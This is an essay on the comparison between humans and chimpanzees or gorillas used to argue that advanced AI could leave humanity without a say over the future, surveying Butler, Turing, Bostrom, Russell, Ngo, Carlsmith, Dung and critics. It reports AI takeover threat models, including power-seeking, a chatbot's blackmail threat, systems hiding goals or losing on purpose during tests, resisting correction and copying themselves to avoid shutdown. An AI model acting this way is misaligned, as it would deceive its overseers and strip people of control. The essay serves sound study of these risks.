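# Chimpanzees, Ants and AI: Comparisons Used to Argue That Humans Could Lose Their Say Over the Future

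## What it means to lose a say, and how an animal comparison argues for it

Many arguments about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence rest on a comparison with animals, in which advanced AI could come to have the kind of power over humans that humans now have over chimpanzees, gorillas or ants. In the plainest version, chimpanzees are still here, and nobody set out to exterminate them, but they have no say in whether a forest stays standing, how warm the climate becomes or where they may live. Humans determine all of that, usually while thinking about something else. The worry is that people could survive the arrival of much more capable machines, and perhaps live well alongside them, but have just as little influence on what happens next.

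Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at virtually every cognitive task. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 public appeal against rushing to build it, uses nearly the same definition and notes that many leading AI companies have made it their stated goal. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour conflict with what its makers or users intended. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the small example of an early version of a leading chatbot that produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and expose a user, which nobody had intended.

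### Extinction, domination, incapacitation and loss of say

Warnings about AI often group several bad outcomes together. The *Statement on Superintelligence* lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence through disempowerment and lost liberties to extinction in a single sentence. Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as his example of permanent disempowerment. The term "loss of control" is also unclear. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that work on the subject often never defines control or says what people would lose. These distinctions matter for the animal comparison because chimpanzees have so far escaped extinction, which makes their situation a poor basis for predicting human extinction, though it may support other conclusions.

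Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. If a pandemic kills every human being, nobody remains to have interests or influence. The other outcomes leave people alive, and the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales defines them carefully in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024).

Domination is power over someone that is held illegitimately. Roughly, someone has power over you if they can get you to do things you would not otherwise do. Having such power doesn't necessarily wrong anyone. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for the sake of their skills and careers. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though one plausible sign is that the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it.

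People can lose their say even if whoever holds power over them never uses it. Suppose AI systems could close any newspaper or clear any town, no court could stop them, and in fifty years they have done neither. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, would still call the people living under these systems unfree, as he does the pets of kind owners. He follows the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that being able to interfere with people at will is enough to dominate them. Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies by asking whether life under a friendly superintelligence would be so bad. Both sides can share Pettit's definition of domination while disagreeing about how much domination matters.

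Incapacitation is the loss of power over daily life, including the power to find food and shelter, form attachments and build a life worth having. For example, AI-run industry could spread over most of the farmland and pollute most of the rivers. The industry would not give anyone orders, but the people downstream would still be able to do very little.

The chimpanzee comparison is about losing a say, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. Humans are disenfranchised when they no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Imagine a population with good housing, good doctors and plenty to eat. It elects councils, but they decide only minor matters, such as the colour of park benches. AI systems decide what gets built, which research goes ahead, who receives energy and whether there is a war, and humans can't change any of these decisions by voting, striking or arguing. These people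 have lost their say, even though they can build decent lives and may well be happier than we are.

The definition applies to humanity as a whole. A dictator who ruled the world through obedient AI would take away nearly everyone's say, but the species would not have lost its say in this sense, because a human would still be in control. Loss of say also comes in degrees. In one of Bales's cases, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. If people also have weapons powerful enough to deter interference, they may govern themselves and flourish, yet have no say in events on the largest scale. Bales concedes that some readers would not call this disempowerment, and leaves the wording partly open. Their objection has some force, but the case is still useful because it shows that people could lose their say without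 being miserable or ruled by others.

### Power over people and power to do things

Bales objects that one short argument for humans losing power uses the word "power" in two senses. The argument is that AI will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that humans will therefore lose power. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Power in this sense means the ability to do things. The premise that one party's gain is another's loss is true only of domination, since nobody can dominate without somebody to dominate. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do far more than before, and so can the patients whose lives are saved. In principle, an AI system could become enormously capable without any human losing anything.

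Whether an AI's gain in power would leave humans with less depends on how it acquires that power and what it then does. Acquiring power is like acquiring metal in this respect. A new mining technique can add to the supply, while theft only moves metal from one owner to another, and when little is easy to reach, even an honest buyer can leave others short. Using power also changes the world that everyone else has to live in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz on how people who plant trees or poison forests determine the possibilities and burdens of later generations. This is the closest the paper comes to the chimpanzee comparison, since a logging company can settle an ape's future without getting the ape to do anything.

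Bales describes three ways AI's power to do things could lead humans to lose their say. AI systems could use it to gain power over people. They could take so much that what remains cannot support a civilisation worth having. Or they could leave people enough and hold nearly everything else, as in the Milky Way case. Much depends on how broad the systems' goals are. A system whose job is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for the world's resources, while a system whose goal is to make money, with no limit on how much or by when, can use all of them.

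Bales thinks it is unsettled whether AI systems will develop unlimited goals, and he finds the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative. But he assesses only takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He mentions but sets aside the possibility that AI spreads into so many parts of life that people can no longer understand the world well enough to shape it. He also sets aside the possibility that many systems with modest aims together produce the same result as one system with a vast aim. Doubts about unlimited goals do little to rule out either possibility.

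### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with the case in question, the target. Here the source is humans and chimpanzees, and the target is AI and humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the general form: the source and target are alike in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, and the chimpanzee argument fits her layout easily.

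| | Source: humans and chimpanzees | Target: AI and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Humans far surpass chimpanzees at planning and invention | Superintelligent AI would far surpass humans at both |
| Difference | Chimpanzees did not make humans | Humans design and train AI |
| Open question | Humans want land and timber where chimpanzees live | What would AI want? |
| Inference | Chimpanzees have no say | Humans would have no say |

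Counting the matching rows is an obvious but bad way to judge the argument. The encyclopedia borrows a counterexample from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody concludes that congruent lines do. Saying that a computer is nothing like an ape is also not an objection on its own, since an analogy, as Dedre Gentner (2025) defines it in *Analogy*, is the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

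The connection down the source column, between humans' greater intelligence and chimpanzees' lack of a say, matters far more. If chimpanzees have no say because humans are more intelligent, there is a relation to carry over to AI. If they have no say because humans inherited ten thousand years of tools and institutions, or happened to want the same land, then superior intelligence alone may give no reason to expect the same outcome with AI. Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia describes, requires a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the inferred one, and no critical difference in the target that would break it.

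An analogy can break down if the two cases differ in a critical way. The theory of heat conduction was strongly influenced by an analogy with fluid flow, but conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, and heat turned out not to be conserved. The chimpanzee comparison could break down at several points. Humans make AI, choose what to train it towards, can talk to it and could decline to build it, and chimpanzees could do none of this with us. Which of these differences is critical depends on how chimpanzees came to have no say.

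A smaller mismatch is that chimpanzees never had any influence over a civilisation to lose. Humans took away their free use of their own forests. Humans already have a say over the future, which gives them some chance of keeping it.

People also use the comparison for two different purposes. One is to illustrate that a group can survive while deciding nothing, and that a more capable group can cause this without planning to. A single real case is enough for that. The other is to provide evidence, by arguing that because this happened to chimpanzees, it will probably happen to us. The encyclopedia makes a related distinction between showing that a hypothesis deserves investigation and giving it some degree of probability.

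Readers can disagree about the chimpanzee comparison in the same way that philosophers disagreed about an old argument for life on other planets. In 1785 Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons, and concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. Susan Stebbing later found the argument fairly plausible because its conclusion was so modest. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about what else might affect whether a planet had life. The chimpanzee comparison succeeds as an illustration, which claims little, but its value as evidence is limited by how little we know about how a superintelligent system would behave.

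Benjamin Franklin could test his comparison between lightning and laboratory electricity. He listed twelve ways in which they were alike, predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, and called for the experiment. Nobody can safely run the corresponding experiment on who ends up governing the world, so anyone who offers the chimpanzees as evidence has to rely on a good explanation of what happened to them and on whatever can be learned from weaker AI systems.

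### Butler's horses and Turing's machines

The comparison predates the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later known for the novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants or animals, with usefulness to humans taking the place of natural selection. He argues that humans are building their own successors by continually adding to machines' power of self-regulation, which will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. In the end, he writes, man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

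Butler expects this to be rather pleasant. He thinks humans will continue to exist and even improve, and will probably be better off tame than wild. Because the machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, they will treat people kindly, as farmers on the whole treat their livestock.

In present-day terms, Butler describes domination and a loss of say, without extinction or incapacitation. It happens without conquest, as more people each day spend their lives tending machines. The letter is at least half a joke (it has a passage on the courtship of steam engines), but its reasoning is worth following. The machines would treat us kindly because they depend on us, and Butler sees how that dependence might end, since machines already help to make machines. He finishes by demanding the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, their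 servitude has already begun.

Butler's comparison to horses and dogs also supports a different argument from the chimpanzee comparison. Humans keep horses because horses are useful to them, and humans and their livestock depend on each other even though humans are in charge. Few people need anything from a chimpanzee, so humans can mostly ignore wild apes.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up Butler's idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He asked his listeners to assume for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. He thought such machines would soon surpass human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. The reference is loose, because *AI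 Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines in the novel never take control.

Later retellings have been even less exact. Euronews (2025), covering the *Statement on Superintelligence*, described Turing as predicting that machines would take control by default. His remark depends on an assumption he had just asked his audience to make, and scholars still disagree about how far he was joking.

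Turing did use an animal comparison in another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* He said pigs or rats might in theory supersede us, but nobody worries because people have lived beside them for so long without their growing much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, he said, they would feel greatly humbled as a species. The animals in this comparison are the possible usurpers, the reverse of their role in Butler's. Turing gives little reason in either talk why a machine that outstripped us would end up in control. Later writers, among them Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, used the great apes to support that inference.

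## Gorillas and chimpanzees: the argument from a more intelligent species

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, developed the modern form of the comparison with apes over about six years. In 2009 the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. In his answer, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humans owe their dominant position to their brains, since our muscles and teeth are nothing special. He credited those brains with our complex societies and the long accumulation of science and technology.

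According to the summary on the Oxford Martin School's page for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and the fate of humans would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. This leaves open whether that fate would be good, since gorillas in a well-run reserve depend on humans just as much as gorillas whose forest is being cleared.

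### Why chimpanzees never switched us off

Bostrom used the apes mainly to argue against a response people often give to worries about AI, that somebody could pull the plug. Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, asked whether fitting each human with a switch on the neck would do much for great apes who resented our encroachment. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), a TED talk, he said that humans do have an off switch, mimed choking, and asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never used it, since they certainly had reasons to. He explained that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent system would do this much better than we can.

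In the same talk Bostrom explained where the human advantage came from. He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 word-symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Witten's brain is somewhat larger and may have a few tricks in its wiring, but the differences can't be very complicated, Bostrom argued, because only about 250,000 generations have passed since the two had a common ancestor. Technology is the immediate cause of human power on this account, and the human mind is the cause behind the technology. If fairly small changes to a brain led from broken branches to ballistic missiles, further changes to whatever does the thinking could have consequences just as large. (Other researchers give accumulated culture much more of the credit.)

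The off-switch comparison works well against the idea that a physical weak point is enough to protect us. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, and people are easy to kill, but neither fact has helped chimpanzees. The comparison is an odd account of what happened to them, though, because they never formed a plan against humanity for humans to foresee. They don't know that humanity exists and can't agree among themselves to do anything about it. People know roughly where the data centres are and were discussing how to shut them down before there was anything to fear. Neanderthals, who could presumably plan, would be a closer comparison, but Bostrom mentions them only in passing and does not describe how they lost.

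In the 2014 interview, Bostrom also denied that humanity has ever controlled its own destiny. He pictured a school bus full of squabbling children, accelerating down a mountain road with nobody in the driver's seat. Humanity could still lose its say over the future even if he is right, because having a say requires only influence, which people do have. Voters, companies and governments all help shape events, even when none of them planned the result, while chimpanzees lack even that much influence.

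### The gorilla problem and the second species

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this worry the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. In a passage quoted by a Cato Institute review, Russell recalls that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what we "deign to allow". A people might keep its autonomy without supremacy, governing its own affairs for centuries without being the most powerful party around, as humanity does in Bales's case where AI systems hold the rest of the Milky Way.

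Russell wrote much of the book to answer the question the gorilla problem raises. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. They start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. A machine that is unsure what we want has a reason to let us switch it off, because our reaching for the switch is evidence about what we want.

Russell (2022) later argued in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives us power over the world and other species, that we will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that we therefore face the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves. He defines power as "the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others". If AI systems had this kind of power, people would keep their say only as long as the systems' objectives allowed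 it. Robert Sparrow would call such people unfree even while they still had their say.

The argument's other common name, the "second species argument", comes from *AGI safety from first principles* by the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks.) Ngo starts from the observation that human intelligence lets us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world to a greater extent than any other species. According to the argument, AI will eventually surpass us at the tasks by which we keep that control, and if it doesn't want to obey us, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo finds the argument plausible but immediately adds that it relies on several vague concepts.

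Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, treats the argument as background. Some people argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that chimpanzees, given the choice and the power, should therefore have been careful about building humans. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". In a 2024 essay, he still recommended it for occasions when one has only two sentences to explain the risk.

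Leonard Dung's 2024 paper defines humanity as permanently disempowered when it can never again determine its own future. Dung uses chimpanzees as his model for the form of disempowerment that people would survive. Whether chimpanzees continue to exist, and how they live, depends on human goals, over which they have little or no influence. All humans would stand in a similar relation to AI. Dung adds in a note that the AI systems must actually exert their power over people's lives, not merely be able to, which puts his definition closer to loss of say than to Sparrow's mastery. The definition also covers extinction, which Dung thinks is the more likely form, so someone can agree with his conclusion without accepting that people will live as chimpanzees do.

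### The argument in numbered steps

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, reduces all this to three premises. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise.) Humans dominate other animals mainly because of superior cognitive abilities; therefore, if another "species" with better abilities appears, control over the future will pass out of human hands and most of that future's value will go with it; and AI will be that species. The middle premise contains several claims, and the argument is easier to test with those written out:

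1. When humans and other animals want different things done with the same land, humans usually get their way.
2. Humans get their way mainly because they have greater cognitive abilities.
3. AI will have greater cognitive abilities than humans.
4. Greater cognitive abilities will do for AI, in its dealings with humans, what they did for humans in their dealings with other animals.
5. So AI will control the future, and humans will lose their say.
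6. A future that humans do not control will lose most of its value.
7. So the future will lose most of its value.

The first line is close to plain observation, though Carlsmith notes that human control over other species still has limits (rats, for example, are hard to clear from a city). Line 2 moves from "humans are more intelligent" to "intelligence gave humans control". This is a causal claim, and the fact that the most intelligent species is also the dominant one does not establish it. Line 4 extends the result to "AI will control us". AI Impacts covers this step with the word "therefore", but it needs the most support because it applies a relation between two kinds of animal to people and something people have made.

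Even if we grant line 4, the argument leaves out what AI would want. Humans took the apes' forests because humans wanted land and timber. AI Impacts quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that conflict comes if two species both want the same thing and only one can have it. His preferred way out was a merger of people and machines. An AI system that wanted nothing we need, or that wanted us to go on making our own decisions, could be as far above us in intelligence as we are above gorillas without line 5 coming true.

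In his fuller version of the argument, Ngo says that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AI much more intelligent than they are, that it will consist of autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with ours, and that AI will gain control of humanity's future as a result. The second and third claims don't depend on the gorilla comparison. In his conclusion, he bases them on how AI systems learn. He argues that many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, that some of the resulting goals will be larger in scope than anyone intended, and that human wishes are too complex for the tools we have for shaping goals.

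Dung uses gorillas to show how conflict can arise without hostility. Humans wanted space to live in and somewhere to take their children, and disempowering gorillas served both aims. Reducing gorilla numbers and keeping gorillas in zoos were never ultimate aims. This is a fair illustration of instrumental convergence. It shows how a powerful party with unrelated goals may behave, but leaves open whether AI will have such goals.

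The comparison with apes does not support the claim in line 6 that the future would lose most of its value. Most humans would say the world gained value when humans, rather than other apes, came to decide what happened in it. The case for line 6 has to come from the particular goals that AI systems would have. Bostrom's example is a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which might use the atoms in our bodies to make them. He thinks most goals would end about as badly if a capable enough system pursued them, but that a future shaped by a superintelligence that shared our values could be very good.

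One of Carlsmith's premises is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and a separate one is that this would be an existential catastrophe. He worries about disempowerment imposed on us by systems we can't control, and doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. Someone who accepts lines 1 to 5 could agree with Samuel Butler that tame humans would probably be better off, or with Sparrow that losing our freedom is bad however pleasant the result.

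### Mice, moths and calculators

If greater intelligence leads to control, we should see this elsewhere in nature. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet never controlled their fate. AI Impacts makes the same objection with elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them in any sense. Because greater intelligence usually gives animals no control over other species, humans are an exception, and their case alone is weak evidence for a general rule.

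The example of chimpanzees and mice is harder to dismiss than that of elephants and moths. An elephant and a moth seldom want the same thing, so their case mostly confirms that the argument needs a conflict of aims. For chimpanzees and mice, the natural reply is that intelligence gives control only above a threshold. A creature has to be able to plan years ahead, explain its plans to others and improve on what others have made before its intelligence is of much use for running a continent. On this account, chimpanzees and elephants are below the threshold, while humans are above it, as an AI more capable than humans would be.

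The threshold answers both animal objections and preserves the claim that intelligence gave humans control over animals. But it weakens the step from there to AI controlling humans, a problem its defenders seldom mention. On this view, humans control chimpanzees because humans are above the threshold and chimpanzees are below it. Humans and AI would both be above it, so both could plan, argue, keep records, build weapons and notice what the other was doing.

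Repairing that step requires showing that a lead still matters when both parties are above the threshold. In some contests it clearly does. Dung's standard example of capability is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would beat Dung whenever he tried, even though Dung knows the rules equally well and can see the whole board. But chess players start with equal pieces and must take turns. Humans would start with the land, factories, power stations and law courts, and a very able newcomer who owns nothing may make no progress for a long time.

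Another difficulty, which AI Impacts notes, is that a calculator is better than any human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone, so "greater cognitive abilities" can't mean greater ability at just anything. Requiring general ability excludes calculators, since they have only one skill. Russell similarly rejects a single scale of intelligence for machines, because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program does the reverse. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence".

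Carlsmith gives a narrower answer that doesn't need a general scale. He asks whether AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. The systems need not be superintelligent or even good at most things, and several specialised systems working together would count. Chimpanzees and elephants can do none of the tasks on this list, and arithmetic is not on it, so the list accounts for the mice and the moths as well as the calculator. It also helps where the threshold failed, because people who are competent at strategy or persuasion still lose to others who are better at it.

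Carlsmith admits that the standard is imprecise, and that the skills which bring power can change as society does. A more serious problem is that he selects the tasks because they bring power, so a system with "advanced capabilities" in his sense has, by definition, skills of a kind that bring power. This leaves open whether a particular system's research or hacking would give it power over people, and the examples of mice and moths don't answer that question.

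### From skill to power

The essayist Mike Brock raises the same question in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026). He complains that podcast guests talk about what will happen when something is vastly more intelligent than we are before anybody has established what intelligence means. The gorilla comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness, but it leaves out which abilities would put a machine in that relation to us and how those abilities would become power over people who may resist. "Better at a task" turns into "generally smarter", and then into "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", so what Brock calls "a comparative adjective" ends up standing for several separate claims.

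His complaint about definitions has substance, because the definitions in use differ enough that a system could do well by one and badly by another. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, arguing that training and prior knowledge can make a system look more able than it is. Bostrom defines it roughly as skill at finding means to an end. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

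The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the related objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through dull and clever humans to AI. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that psychologists have found a general factor linking the cognitive abilities of rats, and that similar work on primates and birds supports the everyday belief that chimpanzees are smarter than mice. Among AI models, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found one factor that explains about 80 per cent of the variation in scores on any given benchmark, from grammar to software engineering. Alexander grants that present models beat people at some things and lose to them at others, but he expects the models to improve until they also beat people at the things they are now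 worse at.

The evidence shows that one general-purpose model can meaningfully be called more intelligent than its predecessor. Russell's examples, a search engine and a chess program, don't contradict this because they are separate special-purpose tools. But Alexander's reply makes the mouse problem worse. If one factor of intelligence runs through the animal kingdom and chimpanzees score well above mice on it, then a high score doesn't bring control by itself. Alexander also compares the dispute to a joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans because things are large in different ways. He rightly observes that a cruise ship is simply bigger than a person, but its size doesn't stop a human captain from controlling where it goes.

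A general factor can therefore answer Brock's first complaint. So can Carlsmith, who says that little in his report depends on the word "intelligence" and invites readers to substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. But neither a threshold of general ability nor a list of skills can answer Brock's second complaint, that the route from skill to power is missing. The best mathematician in the world may have no influence on the budget. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but the model gained no power by solving it.

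Writers who take the risk seriously do describe how humans could lose power to AI. Carlsmith's account begins with capable systems that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans without that understanding because it models only the game. People have strong incentives to build systems that do understand, but making them safe proves much harder than making them attractive enough to release. Some of the released systems then meet situations in which they seek power in ways nobody intended, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Finally, the power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all of this would happen by 2070, and amount to an existential catastrophe, at about 5 per cent. A year later he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

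Dung adds that people might give AI much of what it would need. They already connect models to the internet to make them more useful, and some want AI in military equipment for the sake of efficiency. A capable system online could distribute copies of itself, which would make it very difficult to switch off. Dung defines "capable of disempowering humanity" so that a capable system succeeds if it tries, which makes his last premise true almost by definition. He therefore has to show that such systems are possible, and he relies partly on the familiar idea that humans disempowered other mammals by being cognitively superior. That reliance is a weakness in his argument, and it is where Brock would look for one.

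Brock also argues that choosing actions that lead to an outcome is different from caring about the outcome, and that a machine's resistance to interruption doesn't prove that it fears death. That seems right, but the argument doesn't need the machine to feel anything. A system without feelings could still cut off a town's water supply. Russell says explicitly that we needn't assume a machine will become conscious and form its own objectives, because a very competent machine pursuing a badly chosen objective is enough to cause harm.

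### Chimpanzees did not design us

Carlsmith considers one difference between the cases more important than the example of the mice. Chimpanzees did nothing to deliberately steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Writers who rely on the comparison concede this difference. Russell writes that the ancestors of gorillas produced the human lineage "accidentally". The 2014 summary of Bostrom's book mentions the gorillas and immediately adds that we have one advantage: we get to make the first move.

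Chimpanzees had an even smaller part in our origin than "accidentally" suggests. They did not make humans; the two species descend from a common ancestor. No ape could ever have examined an early human, disliked what it saw and prevented the next one. The developers of an AI system, by contrast, decide what it learns from and which behaviour to reward. They can test it, discard it and train another, and they can restrict what it may do once it is in use. Brock cites a guide by the AI company Anthropic that describes AI agents as models using tools in a loop. The guide also discusses points at which a human checks the work and conditions under which the loop stops, both of which let people keep a say.

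Steering of this kind mostly affects what a system wants and what it may do. It does little to keep the system from being more capable than we are, since developers are aiming for greater capability. If they succeed in giving a superintelligent system the aim of leaving decisions to humans, line 4 fails, and humans keep their say for as long as the aim lasts. Gorillas never had the chance to give us such an aim, so we can't automatically infer our fate from theirs. The question becomes how good the steering is. Carlsmith makes this point in a note, where he calls whether our control will be adequate "a substantially further question".

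Carlsmith's version of the comparison is advice to chimpanzees who are thinking of building humans. Real chimpanzees could not have used this advice, but humans can, because they can choose whether to build AI more intelligent than themselves. The comparison can therefore serve as a warning as well as a prediction, and a reader may accept the warning while rejecting the prediction that we will end up like gorillas.

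Steering an AI can fail because people ask for the wrong thing. Bostrom's example is a system told to make humans smile. It does amusing things while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it takes control of the world and sticks electrodes into people's faces to make them smile. Russell thinks this is the normal danger with machines that pursue a fixed objective, since nobody can specify everything that people care about. He notes that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. On this view, deliberate design is itself a source of danger, one that was absent when humans evolved because nobody gave them an objective.

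Ngo, by contrast, thinks it is a mistake to treat the training objective as a statement of the goal the system will have. He sees the objective as a tool that shapes the system's motivations, which may turn out to be something else. The standard example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but it produced humans, who enjoy sex and use contraception. Carlsmith finds the parallels between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" because they make it look a little more likely that developers will also get something they did not select for. Dung suspects instead that in standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the reward does fix the final goal. Careful work on rewards would then address the main problem, whereas on Ngo's view even a perfectly written reward could produce a system that wants something different.

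Developers can test for either failure, and testing is the part of steering that least resembles anything in the apes' history. It works only if the system behaves in the test as it will later. Dung imagines asking Carlsen to beat somebody at chess and Carlsen losing on purpose. An onlooker would see only that he lost. A capable system with goals its makers would dislike has a reason to hide them, because its makers would correct it if they found out. Dung concludes that developers cannot rely on trial and error with a system able to disempower humanity, because they might not get a chance to correct the first serious error.

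Carlsmith argues that such an error would differ from an ordinary accident because an AI system that seeks power would work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. He thinks other faults in AI can do a great deal of harm, but that people are much more likely to notice and contain them before they become an existential catastrophe.

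Dung states the best reply to his own pessimism, which is that aligning very powerful systems may be continuous with aligning weaker ones. If so, people can learn by trial and error on systems that are not yet dangerous. In this respect humans are in a better position than chimpanzees, which never had a series of slightly cleverer, more humanlike apes to practise on. Whether such practice is enough depends on how far the lessons carry over to systems that could take control, and Dung warns against assuming that they will.

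The recent record gives some reason for caution even with weaker systems. The chatbot's blackmail threat that Bengio and colleagues describe was a failure of steering, though people noticed it. Alexander's 2026 letter makes a different point with evidence that also bears on steering. The models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without anyone having tried to train those extra skills, and they are better at planning, acting independently and understanding their own situation. The last three abilities are close to the conditions of danger that Carlsmith lists. The correlation suggests that a company aiming only for a better translator or programmer may also get more of these other abilities, though it doesn't prove that developers could never separate them.

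Humans could also decline to build such systems, an option the apes never had. In 2014 Bostrom called the question of stopping "somewhat idle" because people all over the world were making small advances and had strong incentives to do so. Dung reaches a similar view, arguing that as computing gets cheaper and ideas spread, many companies and states will be able to build powerful AI, and that it takes only one careless or malicious builder to release a dangerous system. International agreements have restrained nuclear weapons to some extent, but building those weapons requires large, visible projects and makes nobody rich.

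Competition also weakens the disanalogy. Each developer steers its own systems, perhaps carefully, but the market or an arms race determines which systems spread through the economy. If products with fewer checks are cheaper and faster, they will tend to displace the others, and the companies that make them will grow, even if nobody prefers that result. This would be much like the evolution of humans, which nobody directed. Governments could steer the competition in ways that no single company can, for example by requiring the same checks of everyone.

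## Why humans outgrew chimpanzees: brains or accumulated culture

According to the second species argument, humans control other animals mainly because of our superior cognitive abilities. A rival explanation is that our control comes mostly from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that each generation inherits and improves. If better brains alone put humans in charge, then building an AI with a better brain than ours might be enough to displace us. But if brains like ours achieved little until a great deal of inherited knowledge had built up, one very clever machine looks much less dangerous.

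### Vinding's case against the comparison

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the writer Magnus Vinding uses the cultural explanation to argue that the chimpanzee comparison is misleading. He accepts that humans outperform chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, but he thinks the differences that matter are more specific: humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from each other, and cooperate unusually well within their own groups. Over time, he argues, these traits led to two abilities that chimpanzees lack entirely.

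Humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent complex ideas and keep developing them. Any educated person can learn about the history of life or the limits that physics places on space travel, and no chimpanzee can. Vinding calls this a zero-to-one difference and argues that nobody can repeat it. Physicists already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so a superior mind could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists have already discovered evolution by natural selection, and he doubts that later refinements, though they may be valuable, can match the step from having no theory to having one.

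The other ability is building on earlier inventions. Humans went from harvesting only the energy they could digest to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year, and from relying on their own memories to owning libraries and hard disks. AI might harvest far more energy and store far more data, but Vinding regards these as increases in quantity, like those humanity already produces every year.

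Such differences may still be harmful, because differences in quantity can decide who gets their way. An army with bows would lose to an army with tanks, even though both have cumulative technology.

Vinding's argument about timing is stronger. Both leaps took place over thousands of years, between early humans and people today, not when the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Early humans could presumably have learned mathematics if someone had been there to teach them. Better knowledge led to better instruments, such as telescopes, which led to better knowledge, without any single brain needing to improve. Vinding concludes that people misread human history when they expect an improvement to one AI system's "brain" to make it suddenly outstrip the world.

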